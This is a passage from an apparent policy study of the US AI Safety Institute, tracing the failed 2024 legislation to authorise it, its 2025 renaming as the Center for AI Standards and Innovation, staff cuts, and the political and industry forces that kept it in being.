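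The other dealt with temporary fellows, who work for an agency without being federal employees. The adopted text would have required a fellow and the head of the agency to certify that the fellow would not perform work reserved for government officials. It would also have required the agency's inspector general to check each year who was paying the fellows. Nextgov described the measure as a ban on consultants with links to large technology companies, but the adopted text is milder than that.

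*Executive Session* (2024), the committee's own record, shows that the committee then approved the bill by voice vote. Voice votes don't record names, so the number of committee Republicans who supported the institute is unknown. The same record shows a 19 to 7 vote that day for another AI bill, the CREATE AI Act, which would have authorized a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. At least some Republicans must have voted for that bill. The committee may have divided similarly over the institute, with a majority in favour and a substantial group of Republicans against.

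### The attempt to use the defense bill

The bill now needed either time on the Senate floor or a place in other legislation. Each year, members of Congress try to attach their own measures to the few must-pass bills that are nearly certain to be enacted, usually the annual defense authorization (NDAA). In August the law firm Mintz wrote in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that the AI bills were unlikely to pass on their own, and guessed that Schumer meant to attach some of them to a must-pass bill at the end of the year.

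In November Republicans won the presidency and the Senate and kept the House. Supporters of the institute still had a few weeks before the new Congress met in January. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* quoted Obernolte as "highly confident" that at least part of the measure would pass, through the defense bill or another route. Lieu thought it had "a reasonable shot". Rounds, who had just become a cosponsor, argued that one group of experts at NIST would save every agency from hiring its own.

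Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House task force, told NOTUS that Republicans never wanted to sign anything that might spend money or look like regulation, and that without more money a law would be "just noise". NOTUS reported that neither bill included dedicated funding. The House bill did authorize $10 million, but an authorization only permits a later appropriation, so Foster's complaint still holds.

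Leaders of the armed services committees negotiate the final defense bill largely in private. By custom, they accept a measure from another committee only if that committee's senior members from both parties agree. Political scientists call such a stage a veto point because one person or a small group can stop a bill that most members support. Cruz was one of the people whose agreement mattered for the institute's bill.

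The text that negotiators released on Saturday, December 7, left out the institute. Axios reported that few AI provisions had survived and that the package Schumer had been working on with Mike Johnson, the House speaker, had not materialised. The text also left out two other science measures, the authorization of the national computing resource and the renewal of a federal quantum research programme. But the defense bill did establish an AI Security Center inside the National Security Agency. Congress was evidently willing to write a new AI office into law, at least within an intelligence agency that the committees writing the bill already oversaw.

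Schumer told the Senate the following week that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. Axios reported that a few Republican hold-outs in the Senate, of whom it named only Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. The two accounts are compatible if most Republicans were indifferent and let the hold-outs decide.

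Cantwell formally reported the bill to the full Senate on December 18, eleven days after the defense text came out. The Lobby's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, an online record of the bill's progress, shows that it was placed on the Senate calendar that day and lists no later action. The Congressional Budget Office sent Congress its cost estimate for the House bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the same day. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in early January.

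### Cruz's objections and Young's reply

Cruz argued that the bill would write Biden's AI policy into law. According to MeriTalk's report on the markup, he said it would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House political officials and people from large technology companies. Cantwell answered that Biden's order was not in any of the legislation before the committee. This was almost literally true, since the approved text mentions the order only once, in a clause about sharing datasets. But the April version would have had the institute write a generative AI companion to NIST's guide on secure software, a task Biden's order had given NIST in nearly the same words. The substitute the committee voted on removed this task, so Cruz's charge fitted the original bill better.

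Cruz also objected to NIST's role in writing standards that other agencies could use to regulate AI. He pointed to a NIST guide that listed misinformation, environmental harm and the amplification of social biases among the risks of generative AI. The bills' bans on new enforcement powers do not fully answer this objection, because another agency or a state legislature can make a voluntary NIST standard compulsory. The House bill would have stopped governments from using a company's information to regulate that company, but not from adopting NIST's standards.

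According to FedScoop, he accused the companies that supported the bill of pushing for favourable legislation by exaggerating AI's dangers to a degree that would have made Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov laugh. Such suspicion causes trouble for any agency that relies on a constituency for protection. Supporters of the institute presented the long list of technology companies as proof that the bill was sensible, but someone who already suspects an industry of writing its own rules is likely to take the same list as evidence that it is doing so.

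Cruz complained that the administration had given no specifics about its agreements with Britain and other foreign partners. He feared that officials would use them to bring European regulation into American policy. Cantwell replied that the agreements were not binding. Cruz had a reasonable case that Congress should see them, but his amendment went much further and would have required both chambers to approve them. He also warned that heavy regulation would give China the lead in AI, and he wanted any legislation to be "incremental and targeted". That argument is weaker against a bill that required nothing of companies, unless its voluntary standards later became compulsory.

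By December Young was planning to reintroduce the bill. He told Axios that no one had ever offered "a substantive objection" to it, and that he was "happy to call it something else" and to edit it if anyone had concerns. Young was overstating his case. Cruz's concern that voluntary standards would lead to regulation was a substantive objection to the institute's main work, and the committee had taken two of his other complaints seriously enough to amend the bill. But Young was partly right, because much of Cruz's criticism concerned Biden's order, foreign agreements or the people the government had hired, and the sponsors had already removed many of the functions most likely to offend him.

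### Why broad support was not enough

Congress had little time to pass the bills. The Senate committee finished its work just before the August recess in an election year, and the House bill did not exist until September. The two chambers had also approved quite different texts, which Congress would have had to reconcile.

A lack of floor time only partly explains why the institute's bill did not pass, because the Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects. A week before the markup, it had unanimously passed a bill on sexually explicit deepfakes. When a senator objects, the majority leader may need several days of floor time to overcome the objection, and Schumer also needed floor time to confirm judges and fund the government. The institute's bill was short of time largely because Cruz and a few others opposed it.

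Cruz's opposition also carried more weight after the election than it had in July. At the markup he was the senior member of the minority, and he lost most of the votes he forced. By December everyone knew he would chair the committee from January. Senators and companies with business before the committee had reason to avoid a fight with him over an office inside NIST.

Someone could still have made the fight worthwhile by refusing to support the defense bill without the institute, or by giving up something else to get it in, but no senator or company is known to have done either. The institute was one item in Schumer's AI programme, which also included a goal of $32 billion a year in spending. Obernolte called the institute one of his main priorities but was ready to accept part of it. OpenAI had endorsed the Senate bill alongside two others. Americans for Responsible Innovation put authorization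 first, but it was a small non-profit and could not hold up a defense bill.

The defense bill did include two other programmes that the Senate commerce committee oversees. It authorized up to $500 million for regional technology hubs and more than $3 billion to replace Chinese-made telecommunications equipment. Both would send money to identifiable places and firms, many of them far from the coasts, and Rourke thought legislators would respond to that kind of constituency. The comparison is imperfect, since Cruz may simply have had no objection to these programmes.

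The election also gave Republicans a reason to wait. Before November, those who wanted a say in the institute's future had some reason to settle with Cantwell, in case Democrats kept the Senate or the White House. Afterwards, they could expect better terms within weeks, from a committee that Cruz would run and a president who had promised to repeal Biden's order. Delay became more dangerous for the institute's Democratic supporters, but they had little left to offer for a quick deal. Even Young, who wanted the bill, could hope for another chance in a Senate that his own party controlled.

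Support for the bill was real, but it was strongest among people who could not force a decision. A committee majority was enough to approve the bill in July, but in December the sponsors needed the consent of particular people. Broad support did not give those people a reason to agree.

### What a law passed in 2024 would have prevented

Nobody knows what compromise the two chambers would have reached, but the bills' texts show roughly how much it could have protected the institute from a later administration.

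Either bill would have set the body's name in law, so Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who renamed the office in 2025, could not have changed its legal name without Congress. The Senate bill would also have set the consortium's name, so NIST could not legally have renamed that group in 2026.

The word "safety" would have been less secure. The House bill left it out of the office's name, the coalition had endorsed that bill in October, and Young was offering to call his own bill something else. A compromise could easily have removed the word from the office's name about six months before Lutnick did. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that the bill Cantwell and Young reintroduced in February 2026 used the name Lutnick had chosen. A legal name also doesn't control what officials put on a website. In September 2025, President Trump authorized "Department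 of War" as a secondary title for the Defense Department, whose name is set by statute.

A law would have slowed a change in the institute's priorities without preventing it. The Senate bill required the institute to carry out its seven functions, so a secretary could not have openly abandoned one, such as work on detecting AI-generated content. But the bill did not specify how much effort each should get. A secretary who wanted nearly all the staff to work on cyberattacks and foreign threats could have assigned one or two people to everything else. This would hardly have stretched the text, which already emphasised security and helping industry.

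The House bill was looser about the body's activities, listing what they "may include", but stricter about some of the under secretary's duties. It required support for research on safety risks "across several timescales", which would have given officials a legal argument for continuing to study more distant dangers. It also required a yearly account of the body's goals and priorities. A secretary could have changed those priorities, but would have had to explain the new ones to the committees that wrote the law. Another clause bound the staff to federal policies on scientific integrity and gave them a way to report violations anonymously. This might have discouraged officials from altering test results, but would not have required them to publish any.

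The courts would probably have added little protection. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but cannot supervise how well the agency pursues a broad goal. A court might have ordered the institute to hold the quarterly consortium meetings that the Senate bill required, or to submit a late report, but it would not have ordered more research on model safety.

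The Senate bill would have forced NIST to change direction on fairness. Cruz's adopted amendment would have bound every agency, including NIST, whoever was president. NIST could no longer have recommended that developers test their systems for unequal effects on different groups. A compromise with the House might have dropped the provision. If the provision had survived, the law meant to protect the institute's mission would have ended part of NIST's work on AI bias within days of taking effect.

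Neither bill set a minimum number of employees. Both allowed, but did not require, NIST to hire technical experts outside the normal process, and neither reserved those posts for the institute. A later secretary could have left the posts empty, assigned the experts to other parts of NIST, or dismissed staff under the usual rules.

The bills would have protected the institute least on leadership. The April version of the Senate bill created a director who reported straight to the head of NIST. The substitute bill deleted the post, although a reference to the "Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" survived in a later section. The House bill made the under secretary, a Senate-confirmed official, responsible but allowed that person to appoint someone of any background instead. Neither bill gave the head of the institute a fixed term, required technical qualifications or limited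 the reasons for dismissal. The White House could have replaced the head at any time and directed the successor's work within the broad terms of the statute.

Either law would have made it much harder to close the institute. The Senate bill would have placed it permanently inside NIST, so a president would have needed Congress to abolish it or move it to another department. The House version was weaker, since its duty to establish the body depended on Congress providing money and would have lapsed after six years, around the end of 2030. Under either law, an administration could still have legally reduced the office to a few people. A statute might also have helped politically, because Republicans who had voted for the institute would have found it harder to dismiss it as a relic of the Biden administration. But the clearest legal protection in both bills was against closure, which the institute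 has so far avoided without them.

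## The new name and mission of 2025

No statute established the institute, so the new administration could change it without Congress's approval. On its first day in January 2025, the administration revoked the executive order behind much of the institute's work. The director then left, and in June the administration renamed the institute. Its supporters fought the staff cuts but did little to defend the old mission, and several welcomed the new one.

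### From the repeal to the renaming

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation did not close the institute, but Trump also gave the national security adviser 45 days to review Biden's national security memoranda. According to Axios, one of them had made the institute the government's "primary" contact for AI developers who volunteered their models for testing.

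Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on February 5. Whitford (2025) pointed out in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs* that she had helped write Biden's order while working in the White House. That made her an unlikely person to lead the office under Trump. She called the institute's future "bright" in a post quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). NIST's director had left at the start of the year. The week after Kelly's departure, the administration left the institute's staff out of an international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

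On February 19, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff running the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories and research under a 2022 law. Axios described the institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not decided how many people to dismiss.

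On March 3, after a few Republican senators had pushed back, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, far fewer than expected. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff, which spared the AI Safety Institute, where everyone had technical expertise. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) noted that a federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's personnel agency could not order such dismissals at several other agencies. The National Science Foundation was already taking people back.

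The institute's work began to change before its name did. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's consortium a revised research agreement. It no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills members should offer, although NIST's 2023 call for members had specifically asked for expertise in responsible AI. The new agreement also asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the campaign against ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's own scientists as well as their partners. The list of skills is only indirect evidence of what researchers do, though it is more direct evidence than the institute's name.

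On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration was about to adopt that name, and that an early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety." Nobody has publicly explained the change.

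### Why a new office was easy to cut

New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually a year, during which their agency can dismiss them with much less procedure than later. Bloomberg Government reports that the period can last two years and that recently promoted employees may also be on probation. An administration that wants to shrink the government quickly will therefore start with probationary employees.

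The same rule affects old and new offices very differently. Dismissing about 500 people would have removed roughly one in seven NIST employees. But the institute had done most of its hiring within the previous year, so it could have lost most of its staff. MacKenzie warned in *ARI Opposes Firing of NIST Staff* of cuts of more than 50 percent at the institute and in the CHIPS offices. Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the plan might end the institute.

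Axios observed at the time that it was unclear whether officials disliked the institute's work or just wanted the employees who were easiest to dismiss. The difference matters for the theory that supporters protect agencies. Supporters can answer an attack on an agency's work by showing why the work is useful. They have a harder time opposing a government-wide rule about length of service, especially when supporters of other agencies are lobbying the same legislators at the same time.

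Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that Trump and Lutnick would do best to keep the institute's technical staff and add to it, even if they wanted a different policy. The institute's larger supporters soon made a similar proposal to Lutnick.

### The letter of March 10

On March 10, 2025, a week after the dismissals, eight groups wrote to Lutnick rather than to Congress, and copied the White House science office. They had to act quickly because agencies owed the White House plans for further layoffs by the end of that week, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback*. They also had reason to be polite, because Lutnick's department had already scrapped several expert advisory bodies and dismissed hundreds of people at its weather and oceans agency, as FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball* noted.

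SIIA organised the letter and signed it with ARI, the Center for AI Policy, the Center for Data Innovation and four groups representing technology or internet companies. At least five of the eight had also signed in October 2024, but this time no companies signed, and neither did ITI.

SIIA's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025) never mentions the institute or uses the word "safety". The signers defended NIST, whose AI work they described as "begun under President Trump's first term", citing Trump's 2019 executive order on AI and the plan for technical standards that NIST issued that August. They also praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, without mentioning that NIST had published it while Biden was president. The institute would have been hard to fit into this history, since Biden's administration had created it.

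The signers warned Lutnick against "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives", but they did not ask him to preserve any particular line of research. They said they recognised "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach", proposed "a reshaped approach" that would align NIST's expertise with "security and economic imperatives", and offered to help him work out the details. They came closest to the institute's original purpose in a phrase about "maintaining safeguards against emerging threats".

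This was sensible lobbying. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had called NIST's AI expertise "an essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted the rest of the world to follow American standards. The signers used his own argument to support their request not to cut the staff. But they also told Lutnick, the one official who could change the institute's mission, that they would accept a change, and he announced one three months later.

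ARI had sent its own letter the week before to Lutnick and to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. That letter expressed support for the institute by name, so ARI had no objection to mentioning it. The joint letter probably omitted the institute either to get all eight signatures or on a guess that Lutnick would be more sympathetic without the mention.

Todd Young, the institute's main Republican sponsor in the Senate, took much the same position. He had already offered to change the institute's name in his bill. Early in 2025 his spokesman told Axios that Young would wait to reintroduce the bill until the administration's plan was clear, and was open to changing the institute to fit it. This meant that the secretary, whom the bill was meant to bind, would decide the institute's purpose, and Congress could then write his decision into law.

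Young had practical reasons for this. Ted Cruz now chaired the committee that would consider the bill, and his spokesman told Axios that he and the committee's Republicans thought the institute was based on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'". A bill that kept the old name and mission would have had little chance there. Jay Obernolte, who had led the House bill, also planned to reintroduce legislation that would remove "safety" from the name. By the time Lutnick acted, the institute's leading Republican supporters in both chambers had said publicly that they were open to changing its name.

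### The founding mission and the new one

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024) lists the institute's original goals. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the new ones.

| Subject | Founding mission | June 2025 mission | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and spread safe practices | Evaluate commercial AI, find threats and vulnerabilities, and help industry use AI's potential | Safety dropped as the stated aim |
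| Model testing | Test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks" | Test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Kept, with a narrower focus |
| Developers | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary agreements, and a role as industry's main contact in government | Kept |
| Guidelines | Guidance on evaluating models and reducing risks | Guidance on measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary standards | Kept, with more weight on security |
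| Civil society | A partner in the institute's work | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Foreign governments | A network of safety institutes working together | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and seek US dominance of standards | Largely reversed |
| Foreign AI | Not a stated goal | Assess adversaries' models, including for backdoors and foreign influence, and track international competition | Added |

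The most important word in the new list may be "demonstrable". Testers can show that a current model helps a novice with a cyberattack, but it is much harder to demonstrate a danger that researchers expect from later systems, such as a model that resists human control. An official who wanted to stop work on such dangers could cite this wording. The list omits nuclear weapons, though the words "such as" indicate that it is not exhaustive.

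Biden's memorandum had already given the institute much the same job of serving as industry's main contact, but its relationship with other governments changed. Raimondo had wanted allied institutes to develop the science together, while Lutnick wanted the office to protect American companies from foreign rules, which is closer to trade negotiation than to laboratory work.

In the announcement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute could neither censor nor regulate anyone, so his complaint makes more sense as a message to Republicans than as a description of the institute. Bloomberg Government reported that Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher then at George Mason University, had written after the election that many Republicans saw the AI safety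 movement as a progressive cause or as "big tech censorship". Ball also thought that a Republican administration could do focused work on major AI risks that would be politically impossible under a Democratic one.

### Was it a modest change?

ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the announcement "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson pointed to the new office's work on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities. In February, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, he had also said that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", according to MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

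The staff's later work partly supports him. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that the office had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems, and that both companies had made improvements as a result. The British institute took part, so the new language about foreign governments had not ended that partnership. The institute also kept a group of experts from several departments that it had set up under Biden to test AI for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the group was still growing in May 2026. The institute was already doing a good deal of security work before its new mission made security the focus.

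Some evidence suggests that work was interrupted even in the areas that Lutnick kept. When NIST reorganised the consortium in 2026, it announced that it was "restarting" the members' group on chemical and biological security, so the group must have stopped at some point, although the June statement had named both risks as priorities. The institute's own staff may have kept working on the subject in the meantime.

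Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, took the opposite view from Carson. They argued that the old institute stood for reducing long-term risks and answering to the public, whereas the new one put speed and competitiveness first. In their view, security is easier to measure than safety but may be too narrow, because safety includes long-term dangers and a general commitment to minimising harm. They also objected that the government had ignored civil society. In the 10,068 public comments they analysed on the administration's planned AI strategy, close to 94 percent of civil-society respondents emphasised the public interest, responsible AI and safety.

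Those comments were about AI policy as a whole, and people who write to the government are not a representative sample of the public. By the same analysis, fewer than half, 41 percent, of the large technology companies' submissions favoured what Carvão and colleagues call accelerationism. But Carvão and colleagues are right that the June statement leaves out a group the institute used to serve. Another article in Tech Policy Press went further and accused the new office of seeking "capture" when it should seek collaboration with other countries.

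Carson and the critics were looking at different parts of the mission. The technical work on cyber, biological and chemical risks changed fairly little, at least in the first few months. The larger change was in whom the office worked for. In 2024 Raimondo had described scientists working with civil society, universities, industry and the public sector, whereas in 2025 Lutnick described an office that served American industry and the national security agencies. A change in either the technical work or the people it serves can reorient an office, and someone who cared mainly about bioweapons had much less to regret than someone who cared about discrimination.

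### Beaten, indifferent or content

Secretary Lutnick rewrote the institute's mission in a press release eight months after its supporters last asked Congress for a law, which suggests they had lost. Their March letter also fits a group with little power hoping to save what it could. In it, they gave up the institute's priorities in general terms and did not mention its name, at a time when Lutnick's department was dismissing people and closing advisory bodies.

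The industry groups did not behave as though they had lost, which counts against this reading. The day after the announcement, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the software trade association, published *BSA Welcomes Creation of Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). BSA expected the new office to bring clarity and consistency to AI testing and welcomed having one main contact in government. SIIA (2025) also issued a statement of support and told its members that NIST's acting director had written to thank it for the March letter.

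Praise like this is easy to give, and trade associations have good reasons to flatter a commerce secretary. In the same newsletter, SIIA told members that it planned to approach the Commerce Department about export controls on AI chips, which were hurting some of their businesses. A group in that position would probably have welcomed almost any new name. BSA even said it looked forward to learning more about what the office would do.

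Perhaps the companies did not care much. The shrinking list of signers and the absence of any company from the March letter fit this explanation. In February, the offices of Young, Rounds, Heinrich and Schumer all declined to comment when Axios asked about the planned cuts. SIIA's statement on the renaming was one of dozens of June activities it reported to members, including a court brief about Apple's app store and a letter about digital advertising taxes in Illinois.

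The companies kept working with the institute, which indifference does not explain. Axios reported during the worst weeks of early 2025 that none had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were still providing models and engineers' time, a bigger commitment than signing a letter. According to Carvão and colleagues, OpenAI's March submission on the administration's AI strategy suggested that the government "reimagine" the institute as a single, efficient "front door" for companies dealing with federal agencies. OpenAI cared what the institute did, but it wasn't asking Lutnick to keep the mission unchanged.

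That makes contentment the best explanation for most of the industry supporters. The strongest evidence comes from before the election, when nobody had to please Lutnick. The coalition had already accepted a name without "safety", and companies had always praised the institute for being voluntary and technically competent. After June 2025 it was still both, and the companies also had an official promise to oppose foreign regulation. OpenAI's proposal resembles the new mission, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI shaped the mission, because Biden's memorandum had already made the institute the companies' main contact for testing. The companies failed to get a statute, but they could do without one as long as the administration wanted roughly what they wanted.

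The safety groups had more to lose. In February Jason Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the cuts would deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology also defended the institute that week. These groups wanted the government to discover dangers, whether or not doing so helped adoption or trade. The Center for AI Policy signed the March letter, and a day later its *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) asked the White House for compulsory audits of AI systems. The center evidently regarded the "reshaped approach" as a way to keep NIST's experts employed while it argued for something much stronger.

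ARI and BSA both approved of the renamed office, but for different reasons. BSA wrote about clarity, expertise and tools for innovators, and did not mention risk. ARI's Carson welcomed the office's attention to the risks of both domestic and foreign models, and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. If the change had kept the industry contact but dropped the biosecurity tests, it might have suited BSA's members, but it would have been a defeat for ARI.

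Most of the influential supporters had little stake in the parts of the old mission that Lutnick removed. The groups that cared most about fairness and civil liberties had left the coalition in 2024. The groups most worried about catastrophic risks kept some of the testing they wanted, and at least one of them, ARI, accepted this outcome. None of the large AI companies is known to have pressed Lutnick to keep the old mission, so it is unknown whether he would have kept it if they had insisted.

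## What kept the institute in being

Secretary Lutnick could have closed the institute in June 2025 without asking Congress, but he renamed it instead. In a statement that MacKenzie published, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the continuation of the institute's core mission reflected "bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public". ARI had helped to organise that support, so Carson had an interest in crediting it. Another possible explanation is that the administration wanted the institute's work done. ARI itself noted in its announcement that NIST had begun evaluating advanced AI under the first Trump administration, and that the president's new budget proposed to keep funding AI research.

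Three decisions need explaining, and the dates rule out some of the possible causes. NIST spared the institute's staff in March 2025, Lutnick kept the office in June, and the Commerce Department expanded its testing in May 2026.

| Possible cause | In place by | Staff spared, March 2025 | Office kept, June 2025 | Testing expanded, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's reputation | Long before 2023 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
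| Small budget, no regulatory power | November 2023 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| National security role under Biden | October 2024 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Lutnick's support for NIST's standards work | Early 2025 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Republican senators' resistance | February 2025 | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
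| Work on Chinese models | June 2025 | Too late | Possible, as a plan | Possible |
| Tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Too late | Too late | Possible |
| White House concern about new models | Spring 2026 | Too late | Too late | Possible |

Carson's claim is weakest on public support. Voters visibly rallied to the Environmental Protection Agency in the 1980s, but press accounts of the threat to the institute in early 2025 describe senators, lobbyists and companies, and no public campaign.

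### The senators who resisted the cuts

Events roughly fit the claim that Republican senators saved the institute: the senators objected before officials settled on the cuts, and officials then spared the people they were defending. In February 2025 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran had pushed back against gutting NIST. They had some leverage because Moran's subcommittee funds NIST and the government faced a shutdown on March 14 unless Congress passed a spending bill. NIST then dismissed far fewer people than it had planned.

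But the article that reported the senators' resistance also reported that technical staff, including everyone at the institute, would probably be spared. An outsider can't tell whether the senators won that exemption or officials had already intended it. The court ruling against mass dismissals at other agencies, which came at about the same time, may have made NIST more cautious whatever the senators said.

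The senators also seem to have been defending NIST as a whole. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic sponsor of the Senate bill, publicly warned that "weakening NIST" would help China. Young and Rounds would not comment publicly on the cuts, and Young was still holding back his bill on the institute. The senators probably helped shrink the cuts at NIST, and the institute benefited. There is much less reason to think they would have defended the institute alone, and press reports do not connect them with Lutnick's decision in June.

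### NIST's friends and Lutnick's own views

NIST's reputation may have protected the institute more than anything the institute had done. That would explain why the eight groups that wrote to Lutnick in March 2025 praised NIST and never mentioned the institute. It would also explain why Lutnick, in a June statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, said the renamed office would "continue to operate within NIST".

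NIST's long history with AI also helped the institute survive. According to Bloomberg Government, NIST's work on speech recognition goes back to the 1990s, and it set up an AI laboratory in 2018, during Trump's first term. An official who disliked Biden's executive order could therefore regard AI testing as NIST's ordinary business. Dean Ball, the AI policy researcher, told Bloomberg Government that NIST had many fans in both parties.

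A constituency still protected the institute, but it was that of its parent agency, NIST. The institute benefited because it was part of NIST, and any other NIST office could have benefited in the same way.

However, NIST's supporters did not protect everyone there. The CHIPS programme office was also part of NIST and, unlike the institute, had a basis in statute. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, notes that the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act established the office. Yet most of the March dismissals were in the CHIPS offices, while the institute's staff were spared. The comparison is rough, because officials may have disliked the semiconductor subsidies. But it suggests that neither a place inside NIST nor a statute was enough to protect an office's staff, and that technical skill mattered a good deal.

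Lutnick may not have needed much persuading. On February 4, 2025, five AI safety and policy groups wrote to senators in support of his nomination. Axios' *Commerce pick Lutnick gets tech nonprofit backing* (2025) lists them as ARI, the Center for AI Policy, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Progress. They praised several of his positions, including his support for standard setting at NIST. He had taken that position at least a month before the industry groups wrote to him, so their letter can't have been the source of it.

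The endorsement may still have been useful, since groups that had supported him early could expect a better hearing once he was in office. Two of the five, ARI and the Center for AI Policy, signed the March letter. But the groups had endorsed him partly because he already agreed with them, so if he then did what they wanted, that would not show they had influenced him.

### Access to unreleased models

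Under agreements made in August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test their new models early and, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, would also work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. In 2025 the government would have found it hard to get this cooperation elsewhere, because it had no general legal power to demand it. If Lutnick had closed the institute, he would have had to ask the companies to start again with someone else.

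The companies kept to their agreements through the uncertain months, even during the worst of the cuts. The new administration discarded other Biden policies but kept the agreements, and Lutnick made voluntary agreements part of the new mission. Both decisions are what one would expect if the agreements mattered.

But the companies could have signed the same agreements with another office. The National Security Agency already had its AI Security Center, and the Energy Department ran tests for nuclear risks. The companies might have preferred NIST because it has no power to punish them and isn't an intelligence agency. No company is known to have told Lutnick it would stop cooperating if he closed the institute. The agreements gave him a good reason to keep the testing somewhere in government, but a weaker reason to keep the institute itself.

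The agreements of 2026 came too late to explain the decisions of 2025. On May 5 the institute announced that it would also test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

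Handing over an unreleased model without its safeguards is much stronger evidence of support than signing a letter to Congress, because the company is trusting the office with something valuable and possibly dangerous. xAI, which had signed none of the three coalition letters, was now handing over such models. The letters are therefore a poor guide to which companies would work with the institute, though xAI may have been responding to what the White House wanted in 2026 rather than acting out of support for the office.

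The institute's mission changed despite the agreements. NIST reported that the older agreements had been renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused the new terms but accepted them, as one would expect if they valued the testing relationship and were not strongly attached to the old priorities.

### Security work that two presidents wanted

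In a national security memorandum of October 2024, the White House (2024) put the institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing of advanced models before release. The tests would cover risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", a model's ability to act on its own. Where appropriate, they would also cover discrimination, privacy violations and other threats to people's rights. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks. Other agencies had to send the institute the results of their own safety tests within 30 days, and the institute had to report to the president at least once a year.

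If the security role kept the institute alive, its security tasks should have survived the change of administration better than the rest, and they did. In his June 2025 statement, Lutnick kept the office in charge of unclassified evaluations and named the same cyber, biological and chemical risks, but dropped autonomy and civil rights. His list also left out nuclear weapons, but this matches Biden's division of labour and so was not a new restriction. The security role therefore explains both why the institute survived and which parts of its work did.

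If the security agencies depended on the institute, their officials should have argued for it in early 2025. No public evidence shows that they did, but such officials would normally make that argument in private.

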